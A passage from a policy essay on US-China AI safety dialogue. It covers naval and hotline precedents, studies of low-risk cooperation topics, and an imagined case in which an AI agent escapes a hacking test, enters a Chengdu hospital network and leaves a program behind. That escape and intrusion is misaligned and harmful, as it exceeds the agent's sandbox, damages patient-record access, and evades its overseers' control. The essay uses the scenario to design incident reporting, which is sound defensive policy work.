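Other features of the sea agreement are harder to copy. The US government does not command OpenAI's engineers the way a navy commands its captains. When two ships nearly collide, both crews see it, but an AI agent can enter a network without anyone noticing or knowing whose it is. The navies gained little by aiming guns at passing ships, whereas hacking gives both governments intelligence they want. A comparable AI agreement could therefore require companies to contain and report escaped agents, but it would be much less suited to limiting espionage or the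 training of frontier models.

The 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow required even less of the two governments. They agreed to it within about nine months of the Cuban missile crisis. McGuire doubts that Chinese leaders, who have no memory of a comparable crisis, feel the same urgency. The hotline carried written messages, which gave each side time to translate and think, and operators tested it constantly. R Street argues that it was valuable for communicating during crises, not for producing treaties. But it helped only because both governments wanted to use it, and Beijing has left American crisis calls unanswered.

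### Which subjects give little away

Even a modest dialogue needs subjects that each government can discuss without helping its rival. In April 2025, Bucknall and colleagues compared four kinds of technical safety work: verification methods, shared protocols, research infrastructure, and tests of what models can do. For each, they asked whether cooperation could make AI more dangerous in general, help a rival catch up, expose secrets, or create an opening for sabotage.

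The team judged verification and protocols the least risky areas for cooperation. A method for confirming how much computing power a company used need not help anyone build a better model. Similarly, the Open Skies Treaty let countries photograph each other's territory from the air, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. A rival could still hide a flaw in a jointly built monitoring tool, so the team suggests developing such tools in public and paying people who find weaknesses. Protocols pose little risk because they mostly contain what both sides already know. One example is a common definition of an AI incident, which the 2026 channel still lacks.

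Infrastructure and testing looked riskier. A rival could use shared computers to build something harmful. Testers also look for ways to bring out a model's full ability, and those methods can improve the model. For example, asking models to "think step by step" greatly improved their results on many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction into their products.

This complicates the proposals of Sheehan and of MacCarthy and Schonander, which put testing near the center of the talks. Sheehan suggests discussing only broad approaches if the details prove too dangerous. Bucknall and colleagues reasoned from technical features and examples and did not measure how much any exchange would help a rival. They also did not assess how much good each kind of cooperation would do, so the safest subject on their list may not be the most useful.

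In the other 2025 study, Siddiqui and colleagues compared 30 Chinese policy documents with 14 American ones. They adapted their categories from AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, and compared proposed remedies as well as risks. Besides transparency, the two sides' documents overlapped on making systems reliable and consulting a wide range of groups.

However, shared wording can hide different aims. Kimmel notes in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that when governments call for "secure and controllable" AI, they may mean protecting users or protecting domestic technology from foreigners. A study that compares texts could record that as agreement, so it is more useful for finding subjects for a first meeting than for predicting what the governments would sign.

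Kimmel, a former American diplomat, also asked 13 experts to rate 12 possible topics for value and feasibility. Seven were former US officials who had taken part in official talks with China, and six worked on AI safety or in unofficial dialogues. Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable, but the former officials saw a better than even chance of progress on only two topics, nuclear risk and using new models to repair open-source software. The other group was more hopeful about nearly every topic. Kimmel found most of the participants through personal contacts, so the ratings are weak evidence on their own, but the gap is a reason to be cautious about proposals from people who have never negotiated with Beijing.

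### One incident, from first alert to reply

The incident channel agreed in September 2026 is closest to Xiao's design. An imagined case shows what it would need in order to work.

It is 1 a.m. on a Saturday in January in Washington, and 2 p.m. in Beijing. An engineer at an American AI company discovers that an agent has escaped from a hacking test and entered a hospital network in Chengdu. She shuts the agent down, but it has left a program running on the hospital's servers.

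The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) lists late detection and response plans that exist only on paper among the main weaknesses in handling AI incidents.

At 1:30 the company calls a duty officer at CAISI, the US government's testing center. This requires a federal duty to report and staff to answer at that hour. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) suggests a reporting window of about 72 hours, similar to the one in a New York law. That window would let the company wait until Tuesday, which is fine for a full report but far too late for a first warning.

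A US-China channel for AI incidents needs a threshold for when one country should warn the other. VOA reports that Triolo would expect a warning when an AI agent gains unauthorized access to computers in either country, so a break-in at a hospital would be enough. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the channel to cover serious physical or economic harm, such as a hospital shutdown, which a break-in may not have caused yet. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh, defines an incident as an event that endangers life or property and needs an urgent, large-scale response. A hospital break-in might meet that definition, but lawyers could spend hours arguing about it. A workable threshold would cover intrusions that could cause serious harm, since the purpose of a warning is to prevent it.

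At 2:30 the officer sends a written message in English and Chinese, using a form both sides agreed on in advance. It gives the time of the intrusion, the addresses the agent used, a way to recognize the program the agent left behind, and the time of the next update. It leaves out how the model works and how the company tests it. Triolo thinks the channel's durability will depend on protecting such sensitive information.

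Elmgren and Koh say the existing defense telephone link would be useless here because setting up a call requires 48 hours' notice. They would prefer civilian hosts because they expect military bodies to be more exposed to political disputes. The hosts would be the State Department with CAISI on the US side, and the foreign ministry with the internet regulator on the Chinese side. CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address* proposes a standing channel for national security settings as well, where a model might, for example, misjudge an adversary's intentions. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that if the agent had reached a nuclear command system, the news should go quickly to both leaders.

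In Beijing, an officer at the internet regulator acknowledges the message within 15 minutes. This is the step most likely to fail. The officer needs standing permission to confirm receipt without asking a minister, and the confirmation must not imply that China accepts the American explanation. If the two navies have just clashed near Taiwan, even confirming receipt may look like weakness. Regular test messages would make acknowledgment more routine, and Elmgren and Koh recommend keeping the line in use between emergencies.

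Chinese officials will still wonder whether the "accident" was espionage. Elmgren and Koh would exclude deliberate state attacks from the channel, but at first nobody can be sure whether this is one. The contents of the message are better evidence than the assurance that it was an accident. Engineers in Chengdu can check the addresses against the hospital's records, and a spy who wanted to stay in the network would have little reason to send instructions for removing the program. A spy who expected to be caught might send them anyway, so the message makes an accident more likely but doesn't prove it.

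By 5 p.m. in Beijing, the engineers have isolated the servers. An hour later, at 5 a.m. in Washington, the Chinese officer replies that the program matched the description and that two wards have lost access to patient records. He asks whether the agent reached any other Chinese network. CAISI needs the legal power to get that answer from the company before the weekend ends.

China's foreign ministry may protest publicly on Monday, with good reason. At the next regular review, officials from both countries could compare their logs and ask why the first message took an hour and a half. If the review works as the naval ones did, China can raise its complaint there and keep answering the line.
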